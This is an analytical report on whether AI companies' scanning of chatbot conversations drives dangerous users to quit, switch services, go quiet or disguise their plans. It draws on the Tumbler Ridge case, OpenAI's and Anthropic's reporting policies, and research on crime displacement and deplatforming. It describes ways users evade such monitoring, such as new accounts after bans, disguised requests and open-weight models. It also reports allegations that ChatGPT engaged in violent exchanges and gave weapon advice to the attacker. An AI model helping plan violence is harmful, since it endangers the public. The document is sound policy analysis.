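# Does monitoring AI conversations drive dangerous users away from the signals overseers depend on?

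## How AI companies watch conversations and what they do with what they see

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan users' conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as plans for a shooting or the sexual exploitation of children. They ban some of the users they find this way and report a much smaller number to the police. The automated systems and human reviewers that do this work make up a *misuse monitor*. They look for *signals*, which are things a user says or does that let an overseer tell a dangerous user from a harmless one. A *referral* is a report about a user that a company chooses to send to the police, as opposed to data it hands over at their request. Nearly all the signals in a chat come from the user, who can stop giving them. This monitoring and reporting came under wide public scrutiny in 2026, after a mass shooting in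 Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and the company passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not contact the police. The Decoder attributes that decision to management, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, attributes it to the employees.

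On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old behind the account killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Police said about 25 people were injured (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

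OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after they learned of the attack. Once the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban had not caught her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. She added that under its revised rules, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company not alerting the police. Press reports since then allege that the attacker had graphic violent exchanges with ChatGPT in the months before the shooting. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski,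 2026) covers the latest of these allegations. The Canadian Press, in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), pointed out that the magazine article behind an earlier round of reports does not describe its sources.

Detection worked in the June episode. The software flagged the account, and the people who read it were worried enough to argue about it. If anything went wrong, it was the decision that followed. Detection failed with the second account, because the monitoring system never linked its user to the person OpenAI had already banned.

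The ban may also have deprived OpenAI of information, because it closed the only account the company knew to watch. O'Leary does not date the second account, but she mentions it while discussing people who register again after a ban for violence, which suggests that the user opened it after the ban. She also does not describe what was on it. If the user wrote there as openly as before, OpenAI's software missed obvious signals, but if the ban had made her more careful, there may have been little to find.

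### From flag to referral

OpenAI published its procedure two months after the letter, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Alongside its monitoring, the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning help that could enable violence. These refusals don't depend on anyone reading the conversation afterwards.

Monitoring starts with automated detection, for which OpenAI lists several tools. Classifiers are programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as threats. Reasoning models are language models that work through a conversation before assessing it. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists contain items the company has already forbidden. These tools cover behaviour as well as text. OpenAI also says that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern,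 within one long conversation or across several. Some of the signal is therefore in an account's history, which a user leaves behind by switching to a new account that nobody links to the old one.

Trained staff then assess what the software has flagged. They look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because the software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the person meant. A reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, conclude that the user may commit violence, or refer the case for closer review.

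If the reviewer finds a serious enough breach, OpenAI disables the user's account, bans any other accounts it can tie to the same person and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal the ban. Most enforcement ends at this point, including most bans over violence. OpenAI says a ban makes clear to users that they have crossed a line. Banned users also learn that the monitor exists and roughly what set it off. Users learn the same things from newer measures. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

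A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It can also contact people closer to the user. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert when OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

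### The threshold and how OpenAI loosened it

In August 2025, two months after the Tumbler Ridge ban, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It also said that it did not refer users who threatened to harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy. After the shooting, the company described its test for referral as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and said it had found no credible or imminent planning on the account banned in June (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, 2026).

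A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and to be able to act on it, and imminent if the act seems likely to happen soon. Long descriptions of shootings that name no victim, weapon or date may meet neither standard.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun to change this several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts. Reviewers now accept that someone may be close to committing an attack without having told ChatGPT the target, method or timing. The published test has changed little, and the April 2026 description still requires an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI changed what its reviewers accept as evidence of that risk, which an outsider comparing only the published wording would hardly notice. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking accounts banned under the stricter reading. Such a review might have brought the June account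 to light before February.

Two measures help in judging a change like this. *Recall* is the share of dangerous users whom the monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are dangerous. A monitor can have high recall but low precision, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service has 300 million users, of whom 300 are planning an attack. The monitor flags 240 of them, so its recall is 80 per cent. It also wrongly flags one in every ten thousand harmless users, a low error rate that still amounts to about 30,000 people. Precision is then 240 out of 30,240, or about 0.8 per cent. Human reviewers have to pick out the 240, mostly from text that a novelist, an angry teenager or someone making a bad joke could also have written.

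A looser threshold for referral should catch more dangerous users but also refer more harmless ones to the police. A stated target, weapon and date are among the easiest details for a careful person to leave out, so a rule that requires them mainly catches careless users. The newer rule depends less on explicit statements, which probably makes it harder to evade just by being discreet, though OpenAI has published no figures that would test this.

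### What Anthropic and other companies disclose

Anthropic has published much less about its procedure. One of the fuller outlines comes from an arrest report in Florida, where the company had told police about a user who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. They wrote that the user's statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and that the team reported them. This sequence is the same as OpenAI's, except that the middle steps are missing.

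Anthropic's stated grounds for disclosure are broader than OpenAI's. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic may share personal data with the police where it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Unlike OpenAI's test, this wording covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic requires valid legal process such as a warrant, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Its written condition for answering the police without a warrant is therefore stricter than its condition for approaching them unasked. It is hard to know how Anthropic applies the broader wording in practice. The commentator Markus Brinsa complains that its policies omit who makes the decision, how fast, against what threshold, and what happens to the conversations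 that reviewers decide not to report (Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*).

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a copy of the company's rules from before their revision in November 2026, contains the commitment that "we will report to relevant authorities" when Anthropic detects child sexual abuse material or the enticement of a minor. The policy uses "may" for violence, which leaves the company discretion over whether to report it.

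Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second source of information besides the company's own detection, at least for the features that European law covers. User reports can reveal a lot on a social network, where other people see a threatening post, but no other users see a private conversation with a chatbot. The company has to learn of a plan from what the user types and does there, or wait for somebody outside the service to notice.

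Meta's published terms are even vaguer. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, which sets their wording beside Anthropic's, quotes Meta as reserving the right to "access, preserve, and share information with regulators" and others. The terms don't specify how Meta would come to use that right.

In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a generative AI provider that detects illegal content or misuse of its model to stop the output promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). These reports are not referrals in the sense used here, because the company does not decide whether to make them. Some people in Canada also want a reporting duty, or a public body to screen reports before they reach the police.

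### How many people the companies report

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It disclosed the number on 30 October and promised its first regular safety report for early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with any earlier quarter, or how many users and conversations it came from. OpenAI said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it supported this only with links to two news stories, one of them about a man in Brazil whose lawyer denies his guilt.

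Anthropic's transparency page lists bans, appeals, child-safety reports and legal requests, and has no count of referrals over violence at all.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than it refers cases of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that reviews such reports and passes them to the police. Per quarter, that is roughly three hundred for every referral over violence. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image and that follow-up reports count towards the total, so the figure is not a count of offenders.

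Part of the gap comes from the kind of evidence involved. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, 12,614, or about five in six, came from hash-matching (Anthropic, 2026). The software recognised a file that someone had already identified as illegal, so nobody had to work out what the user intended. A plan to attack a school has no known file to match, so detecting one depends on interpreting what the user writes, and on the user's willingness to write something that can be interpreted. The child-safety totals are therefore a poor guide to how well the same companies detect violence.

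Ban totals are an even weaker measure of danger. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) had reported for the previous half-year. Those bans cover every sort of violation, including use from countries where the company does not offer its service. Users appealed 398,000 of the later bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the previous half-year. The increase may reflect more mistaken bans, but the rate covers only users who appealed.

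OpenAI also reports that in the first half of 2026 governments sent it 620 requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. The authorities already had somebody in mind when they made these requests, so the figures do not measure what the monitor found.

Even a complete count of referrals would not show whether dangerous users had given up their plans or only stopped mentioning them. Referrals could rise because of more dangerous users, more users of every kind, better software or a looser threshold, and a fall is just as ambiguous. Suppose that the invented service's reviewers are perfect and refer exactly the 240 dangerous users whom the monitor flags. Half of the 300 attackers then hear about the monitor and stop mentioning their plans. The monitor flags 120 of the other 150, so referrals drop from 240 to 120, while total flags barely change, from 30,240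 to 30,120. The company would see the same figures if that half had abandoned their plans. If they abandoned them, 150 attackers remain and recall is still 80 per cent. If they only stopped mentioning them, there are still 300 attackers and recall has fallen to 40 per cent.

### What a user may do on learning of the monitor

Users have had plenty of chances to learn that AI companies monitor conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed deep inside a long post about mental health that it scanned conversations and might go to the police. Al-Sibai covered the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Arrests have since made the news, and the sheriff in the Florida case used the arrest there to tell the public that nobody is truly anonymous.

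The great majority of the people who hear such warnings are planning nothing. Some may still avoid lawful conversations or requests for help because a company might be watching, which is known as a *chilling effect*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, expects as much. If people come to believe that anything they tell a chatbot could trigger a police report, their conversations will change or stop, according to CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*. That is a prediction, with no measurement behind it so far, and it concerns users in general. The narrower question is whether the dangerous ones react too, and whether the monitor ends up seeing less of the danger it was built to find. Someone who is planning serious harm and learns of the monitor can do one of five things:

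- Give up the plan, because the risk of getting caught is too great. This is *deterrence*.
- Leave. The person keeps the plan and takes it to another place, service or method, which is *displacement*. One possible destination is an *open-weight model*, an AI model that anyone can download and run without its maker seeing the conversations.
- Fall silent. Under *silence* the person goes on using the service, perhaps for schoolwork or company, and no longer reveals the plan there.
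- Disguise the plan. The person still uses the service to prepare, but changes what the monitor sees, for instance by giving an innocent reason for a request. This is *disguise*.
- Carry on as before, out of ignorance, disbelief or indifference, or because talking about the plan is part of the attraction.

Only the last leaves the signal intact. After any of the first three, the company can see only that the threatening messages have stopped, and it can't tell well-disguised messages from ordinary use.

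## When a loss of signal makes people less safe and when it does not

Suppose that some dangerous users do react to monitoring, and that the company sees fewer of them as a result. The public could still be safer, provided the company does enough about the ones it still sees. A simple formula helps to keep track of the gains and losses:

Users seen = N × k × d × r

N is the number of people planning serious harm, and k is the share of them who use the monitored service. Of those users, a share d reveal the plan there, and the monitor catches a share r of those who do. Recall among the service's users is d × r, so it can fall because fewer of them reveal their plans, even if the software has got no worse.

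Deterrence lowers N, displacement lowers k, silence lowers d, and disguise mainly lowers r. The nearest evidence on k comes from extremist communities that large platforms have removed, and the nearest evidence on d comes from patients who learn that a therapist may report them. Only a fall in N is good in itself. When any of the others falls, the company loses information while the plans continue.

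### Fewer users seen, more plans stopped

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people planning harm, 80 per cent use the service, half of those reveal the plan, and the monitor catches half of those who reveal it. The company therefore identifies 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 200 people. It bans them all, and the ban ends 10 per cent of their plans, or 20.

The company then starts reporting such users to the police, and users find out. Some people leave, so k drops to 0.6. Others stay but stop talking about their plans, so d drops to 0.3. The monitor is as accurate as before but now detects 90 people. If police attention ends half of their plans, it stops 45.

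The company has lost sight of more than half the people it used to see, yet more than twice as many plans end. A report is five times as effective as a ban in this example, so reporting stops more people as long as the number of users seen falls by less than 80 per cent, leaving more than 40 of the original 200. More generally, reporting stops more people than banning when the share of users the company still sees is larger than the success rate of a ban divided by that of a report.

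A lot depends on the assumption that the police stop half. With 90 people in view, they have to stop at least 22 per cent for reporting to match the old policy. Whether they would is unknown, since OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals led even to an arrest. An officer who visits someone with no weapon and no criminal record may be able to do little.

The example also treats all 1,000 people as equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. Careful people seem more likely to disappear from the company's view, and they may also be better at carrying out an attack. Under the old policy, bans stopped 11 of the 110 people whom the company no longer sees and 9 of the 90 whom it still sees. For the old policy to have prevented more harm, the missing 110 would have to be, on average, more than three times as dangerous as the rest. That gap is large but conceivable if most of the people who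 keep talking are venting and most of those who go quiet are preparing an attack.

### What open talk is worth

Talking to a chatbot may do some good even if monitoring misses the conversation and the company does nothing. Someone who describes a plan may get a reply that calms them down or persuades them to see a doctor.

Suppose that talking openly dissuades 10 per cent of the people who reveal a plan. Before the company starts reporting, 400 people reveal one and 40 of them are dissuaded. Afterwards, only 180 reveal one and 18 are dissuaded. Bans or police attention end another 20 plans under the old policy and 45 under the new one, which brings the totals to 60 and 63. Reporting is then only slightly better than the old policy, though it looked more than twice as good when the count included only plans ended by bans or police attention.

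These totals count twice anyone whom the conversation dissuades and the police would have stopped anyway. If the two effects are independent, the corrected totals are 58 and 58.5. Without the correction, the old policy has the higher total once open talk dissuades more than about 11.4 per cent of those who speak.

Whether losing the signal makes people less safe depends on how much these users' conversations with a chatbot contribute to safety, which nobody has measured for people planning violence. The conversations might even make people less safe. Some of the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are that ChatGPT took part in graphic violent exchanges with the attacker, and if a chatbot contributes to a plan, people are safer when the user stops talking to it.

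The example also leaves out deterrence, because it holds N fixed at 1,000. Even modest deterrence could stop more plans than the police do. If police reporting frightened just 5 per cent of the 1,000 into giving up, that would end 50 plans, compared with the 45 that the police ended in the example. None of those 50 would appear in the company's statistics as a success.

### What happens to false alarms

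Losing dangerous users also makes the remaining flags less reliable. Another invented service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its monitor flags half of the dangerous users (500 people) and one in every 100,000 harmless users (about 10,000 people). Precision, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is therefore 500 out of 10,500, or about 4.8 per cent.

If half of the 500 then leave or go quiet, the monitor flags 250 dangerous users and the same 10,000 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 2.4 per cent. Reviewers now read 41 flagged cases for each dangerous user they find, up from 21, although their total workload barely changes.

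Lower precision can make it harder to defend the earlier example's assumption that police end half the plans. If reviewers can't tell the cases apart, officers spend more of their time on novelists and angry teenagers, and may start treating new reports as false alarms.

Harmless users may also react to monitoring. If they stop writing violent fiction on the service, false alarms fall, which raises precision. False alarms would have to fall by half, to 5,000, to bring precision back to 4.8 per cent. If they fell further, precision would be higher than before, even though the monitor was missing more dangerous users. Higher precision therefore does not prove that the company still sees the people it is looking for.

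### Why a fall in flags does not show its cause

As with referrals, a company can't tell from a fall in the number of people it sees whether users gave up their plans or only hid them. In the first example, the company would also have seen 90 people if 550 of the 1,000 had given up and the rest had behaved as before.

The company observes only the product of the four factors. It can estimate r by planting test conversations and checking whether the monitor catches them. It has no comparable way to estimate N, k or d, because all three depend on people who don't tell the company what they intend. Timing doesn't help much in distinguishing deterrence, displacement and silence, since all three would begin when people hear about the reporting.

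Telling whether people have given up or moved elsewhere takes evidence from outside the service. If threatening conversations rose at a rival company just as they fell at this one, that would suggest people had moved there, although the rival might simply have improved its software. If they did not rise, people might have given up or moved somewhere that nobody monitors. The number of attacks would be the best evidence in principle, but mass shootings are so rare, and have so many causes, that the effect of a change in one company's policy would be very hard to detect.

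### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have a similar problem when the police crack down on a street and crime there falls. The offenders may have stopped, or they may have moved nearby. Researchers check for this kind of displacement by measuring crime in the surrounding area, at other times of day, or against other kinds of target. Sometimes they find the opposite, called *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls in places or categories that the measure did not target.

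Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier where it happens, such as better security in a shop. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave 572 separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police forces, breaks down the results:

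| What might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactics | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement is the exception in every row, as the usual summary says. The summary also says that diffusion is about as likely as displacement, but that is true only when the checks on place are included. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28 per cent) and diffusion 52 times (17 per cent). This matters for AI monitoring, where a change of tactics, which resembles disguise, is at least as worrying as a move to a nearby place.

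The counts are also rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the numbers as a general guide. They show how often displacement appeared, not how large it was. A smaller group of 13 studies had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the original gain. Guerette and Bowers found that where crime did move, on average less of it moved than the measure had prevented.

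Evidence on hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on a few streets or addresses with a lot of crime, is stronger because many of the studies are randomised experiments. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Crime fell modestly in the targeted places, by an average of 0.13 standard deviations relative to the comparison places. Forty tests also measured crime nearby, typically within a block or two. In 29, the results leaned towards the benefit spreading to nearby places (diffusion), and in 11 towards crime moving there (displacement). Only one of the 11, a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant.

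One of the largest experiments in the review, in Bogotá, is an exception. Researchers randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, and 756 of them got more policing, better municipal services or both. After intensive patrols, property crime appeared to shift to nearby streets, rising there by more than it fell on the targeted ones. The results for violent crime were mixed. Braga and colleagues point out that treated and untreated segments lay next to each other, which may have made the comparison less reliable.

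*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 quasi-experimental studies, found that displacement was uncommon in medium-sized and large areas, as it was in hot spots.

All of this research misses offenders who travel to another city or switch from burglary to internet fraud. Braga and colleagues quote the criminologists Barr and Pease, who argued that if displacement were complete, some of it would fall outside the area or types of crime a study covered, or be spread too thinly to distinguish from normal variation. Barr and Pease concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue". The reviews are therefore good evidence that crime doesn't always move somewhere nearby, but weaker evidence that it doesn't move at all.

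### Which offenders move

The average rate of displacement may poorly predict how the people AI monitoring is meant to find will behave. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders move depends on their motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives, and whether another opportunity is close by. Opportunists tend to stop. A casual shoplifter, for example, is unlikely to cross town just because the local supermarket has hired a guard. Career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to find another target.

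Someone planning a mass shooting is hard to classify. The guide classes most violence as "expressive", or driven by emotion, and expects such offenders to move less once their situation changes. That seems reasonable for a fight outside a bar, but someone who has planned an attack for months has the persistence of a career criminal as well as emotional motives.

Familiarity and opportunity are clearer reasons to expect displacement. Burglars who change neighbourhoods have to learn new streets and exits, which is a large part of why so many don't move. Changing chatbots takes a minute, and the new one works much the same way. The low displacement rates in crime research come from settings where moving is hard, so they probably understate how readily AI users would leave.

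Diffusion of benefits also means something different for a monitor. It happens partly because offenders overestimate how far a crackdown extends. Similarly, someone who reads that OpenAI reported a user may assume that every AI company does this and become careful on all their services. Criminologists can count a wider drop in crime as a benefit because they measure crime itself, often through victims who call the police. An AI company measures only what users reveal, so if caution spreads to other services, it can't tell whether people have given up their plans or are just hiding them.

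### Whether people switch methods when they lose their guns

American gun-removal laws provide a test with people in much more serious trouble than a shoplifter. In more than 20 states, a court can issue an *extreme risk protection order*, which temporarily takes guns away from someone who seems likely to harm themselves or others. Like a user whom a company has reported, that person knows the authorities have noticed. Most of the research concerns suicide, and researchers study whether people who can't get a gun use another method instead, which is displacement from one method to another.

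Kivisto and Phalen (2018), in *Effects of Risk-Based Firearm Seizure Laws in Connecticut and Indiana*, studied the first two states to pass these laws. They compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose suicide rates had followed the same path before the law. In Indiana they estimated 383 fewer gun suicides over ten years and 44 more by other methods, so few people seemed to switch. In Connecticut, after the police began enforcing the law more heavily in 2007, they estimated 128 fewer gun suicides but 140 more by other methods, which would mean that switching cancelled the whole benefit.

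The Connecticut result is weak, though. When the researchers ran the same comparison on states that had passed no such law, 11 of them showed a larger rise in suicides by other methods, so the rise in Connecticut could easily be chance. A more conventional regression reversed the pattern. In that analysis, suicides by other methods rose by about 10 per cent in Indiana, just short of significance under a stricter test, and did not rise in Connecticut. The reduction in gun suicides appeared in both analyses, but the evidence of switching depended on which one the researchers used.

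Swanson (2019), in *Understanding the Research on Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, raised a more basic objection. Death records for the people who had actually lost their guns showed 15 suicides by other methods in Connecticut and 7 in Indiana, but Kivisto and Phalen had attributed 140 and 44 such suicides to the laws. It is hard to see how a gun-removal law would lead people to hang or poison themselves if nobody had taken their guns. The same objection applies to the estimated benefits. Kivisto and Phalen's estimate of 383 lives saved in Indiana is almost as large as the 395 removal cases that Swanson and other researchers had studied there, so nearly all of those people would have had to die without the law.

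Following individuals avoids that problem but brings others. In *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024) matched 4,583 people under these orders with death records and found 45 suicides, 20 of them with a gun. They used each method's fatality rate to estimate how many suicide attempts the 45 deaths represented, then assumed that 39 per cent of those attempts would have involved a gun if guns had been available. This gave about 314 expected deaths without the orders, or one life saved for every 17 orders. Assuming 28 per cent instead gave one life saved for every 23 orders.

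The estimate depends heavily on ten deaths in the study, eight from overdose or poisoning and two from cutting. Because these methods are rarely fatal, Swanson and colleagues infer about 700 attempts from those deaths, and these attempts account for 80 per cent of the expected deaths. One or two fewer deaths from cutting would have changed the estimate a good deal.

The calculation assumes that every suicide attempt would have happened anyway and that the order changed only the method. Even then, the order saves lives, because about nine in ten attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with about one in ten by other methods. Displacement therefore does less harm when the substitute works less well, which a simple count of switchers would miss. For AI users, it matters a great deal whether the place they move to is as useful for planning an attack as the service they left.

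More recent work has not settled how many people switch methods. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that had passed these laws with counties in eight states that had passed no gun laws for several years. In the year after a law passed, it found 3.79 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people and no significant change in suicides by other methods. It concludes that the laws saved an estimated 675 lives without leading people to use other methods.

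That conclusion looks too strong. The estimated fall of 3.79 per 100,000 is larger than the average gun suicide rate in the counties with the laws, which was only 2.1 per 100,000 over the whole study. The estimate for suicides by other methods is also imprecise enough to be consistent with an increase of nearly 2 per 100,000, which would cancel about half the benefit. In the fourth year, suicides by other methods were 8.08 per 100,000 higher. Brown and colleagues do not attribute changes that late to the orders, because all four states had passed other gun laws by then. But that increase is also implausible, because it is larger than the average rate of such suicides, and it suggests that the model's estimates of size are unreliable for both increases and decreases.

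Evidence on violence against others is more limited. Rochford and Ashok (2026), in *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, examined ten states separately. Shootings fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island and did not change detectably in four other states. The remaining four had no good comparison. The study counted only incidents with guns, so it could not detect a switch to knives or cars.

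Arrest records can show some of that switching. UC Davis Health's *Data suggests ‘red flag laws’ are linked to sustained reductions in arrests* describes a study of 679 Californians under these orders. Compared with the six months before the order, their arrests for violence of any kind were 71 per cent lower while it was in force and 75 per cent lower in the six months after it expired. If people had swapped guns for other weapons, these arrests should have fallen less. However, courts issue these orders at moments of crisis, sometimes after an arrest, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. People may also have become better at avoiding arrest.

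These effects are hard to detect in the general population because so few people are involved. A study of San Diego County found no significant change in violence or suicide, but Swanson and colleagues note that the courts there had issued only 355 orders in four years, among 2.6 million people. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter from a user base hundreds of times that size, so their effects are unlikely to show up in national crime figures. Researchers studying gun orders can instead use court files, arrest records and death certificates to follow the same person before and after an order, whereas an AI company's record of a user ends when the user leaves.

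## What happened when extremist groups were removed from large platforms

An AI company loses track of users who leave, but members of an extremist group removed from a social network often reappear on another public site, where researchers can count them. Studies of *deplatforming*, the removal of a person or community from an online platform, are therefore some of the best evidence on how many people move when a large service removes them, and on how much of their activity is still visible afterwards.

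Much of this research concerns Reddit, which consists of thousands of forums called subreddits. Reddit can close a subreddit without closing its members' accounts. The members may then post in other subreddits, on another site, or on both, or they may stop posting anywhere that researchers look.

### Communities that moved together

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Reddit stopped most members from posting there in February 2020, and they moved to a backup site that the forum's moderators had already built. r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks condemn them to loneliness. The movement has links to several mass murders. Reddit banned the forum in November 2017, and a core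 member then opened a replacement site.

The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move and estimated how far activity dropped at the move. Daily posts fell by 55 per cent of their earlier average in the Donald community and by 73 per cent in the incel community. The number of newcomers fell by about 30 per cent in the Donald community and to almost zero in the incel community. r/Incels had 18,088 posters in its last 120 days, and the new site had 2,270 in its first 120.

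People who moved posted more on average than the old membership had, by 31 per cent in the Donald community and 123 per cent among the incels. Most of the increase reflects which members moved, rather than members becoming more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people with the same username on both Donald sites and 286 on both incel sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move, by about 43 per cent in the Donald community and 31 per cent among the incels.

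The researchers also found that the busiest of these users cut back their posting the most, while the quietest roughly doubled theirs. They take this as a sign that the move did not energize a dedicated core. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they sorted users by how much they posted during one period, and people picked for a busy or quiet period tend to drift back towards their usual level whatever happens to their forum.

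Hostility rose in the Donald community, but the incels showed no significant change. The researchers measured it with Google software that scores how likely a post is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Among posts about the Donald community's favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share rated toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 42 per cent. That share also rose among people whom the researchers could follow from one site to the other, so the increase did not come only from the angriest members being the ones who moved.

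None of this measures preparation for violence. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether half as many posts, each 10 per cent more toxic, would be better or worse for the public.

Groups also differ in how much the forum meant to their members. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), Monti, Cinelli and colleagues compared two forums that Reddit banned: r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people and was banned in 2015, and r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum banned in 2018. Many members of both forums went to Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with hardly any moderation. The last row of the table and the row for people who used both sites were calculated by subtraction from the shares in the paper.

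| After the ban | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 users) | r/FatPeopleHate (70,739 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 30% | 65% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | about 30% | about 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit, not seen on Voat | about 20% | about 16% |

QAnon followers were five times as likely as the other group to move completely from Reddit to Voat. They also rebuilt more of their social network, with 16.7 per cent of their old connections reappearing on Voat, compared with less than 10 per cent for the other group. Both groups posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and a larger share of their posts was toxic.

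These shares are estimates. Monti and colleagues assumed that any surge in new Voat members after a ban came from the banned subreddit, and they used people who kept their username to estimate how many had also left Reddit. The exact percentages depend on those choices, but the gap between the two groups persists.

Searching for people who say they are moving would be simpler but works badly, as *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) shows. In the 90 days after the FatPeopleHate ban, activity in the matching part of Voat rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750. The number that talked about moving rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share of the total fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent.

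Ahmed also compared a keyword filter with a human coder at finding messages in which people said they were moving. The filter's recall was 13 per cent and its precision 20 per cent, so it missed most of these messages, and four in five of its hits were wrong. Only one person did the coding, on 609 messages, but the result suggests that looking for users who announce they are leaving may be an unreliable way for companies to measure displacement.

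### Sites and individuals

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used unusually good data on what Parler's users did next. The Nielsen Company pays panels of Americans to let software record what they visit online, so the data included people who read without posting and covered ten other fringe services, including Telegram.

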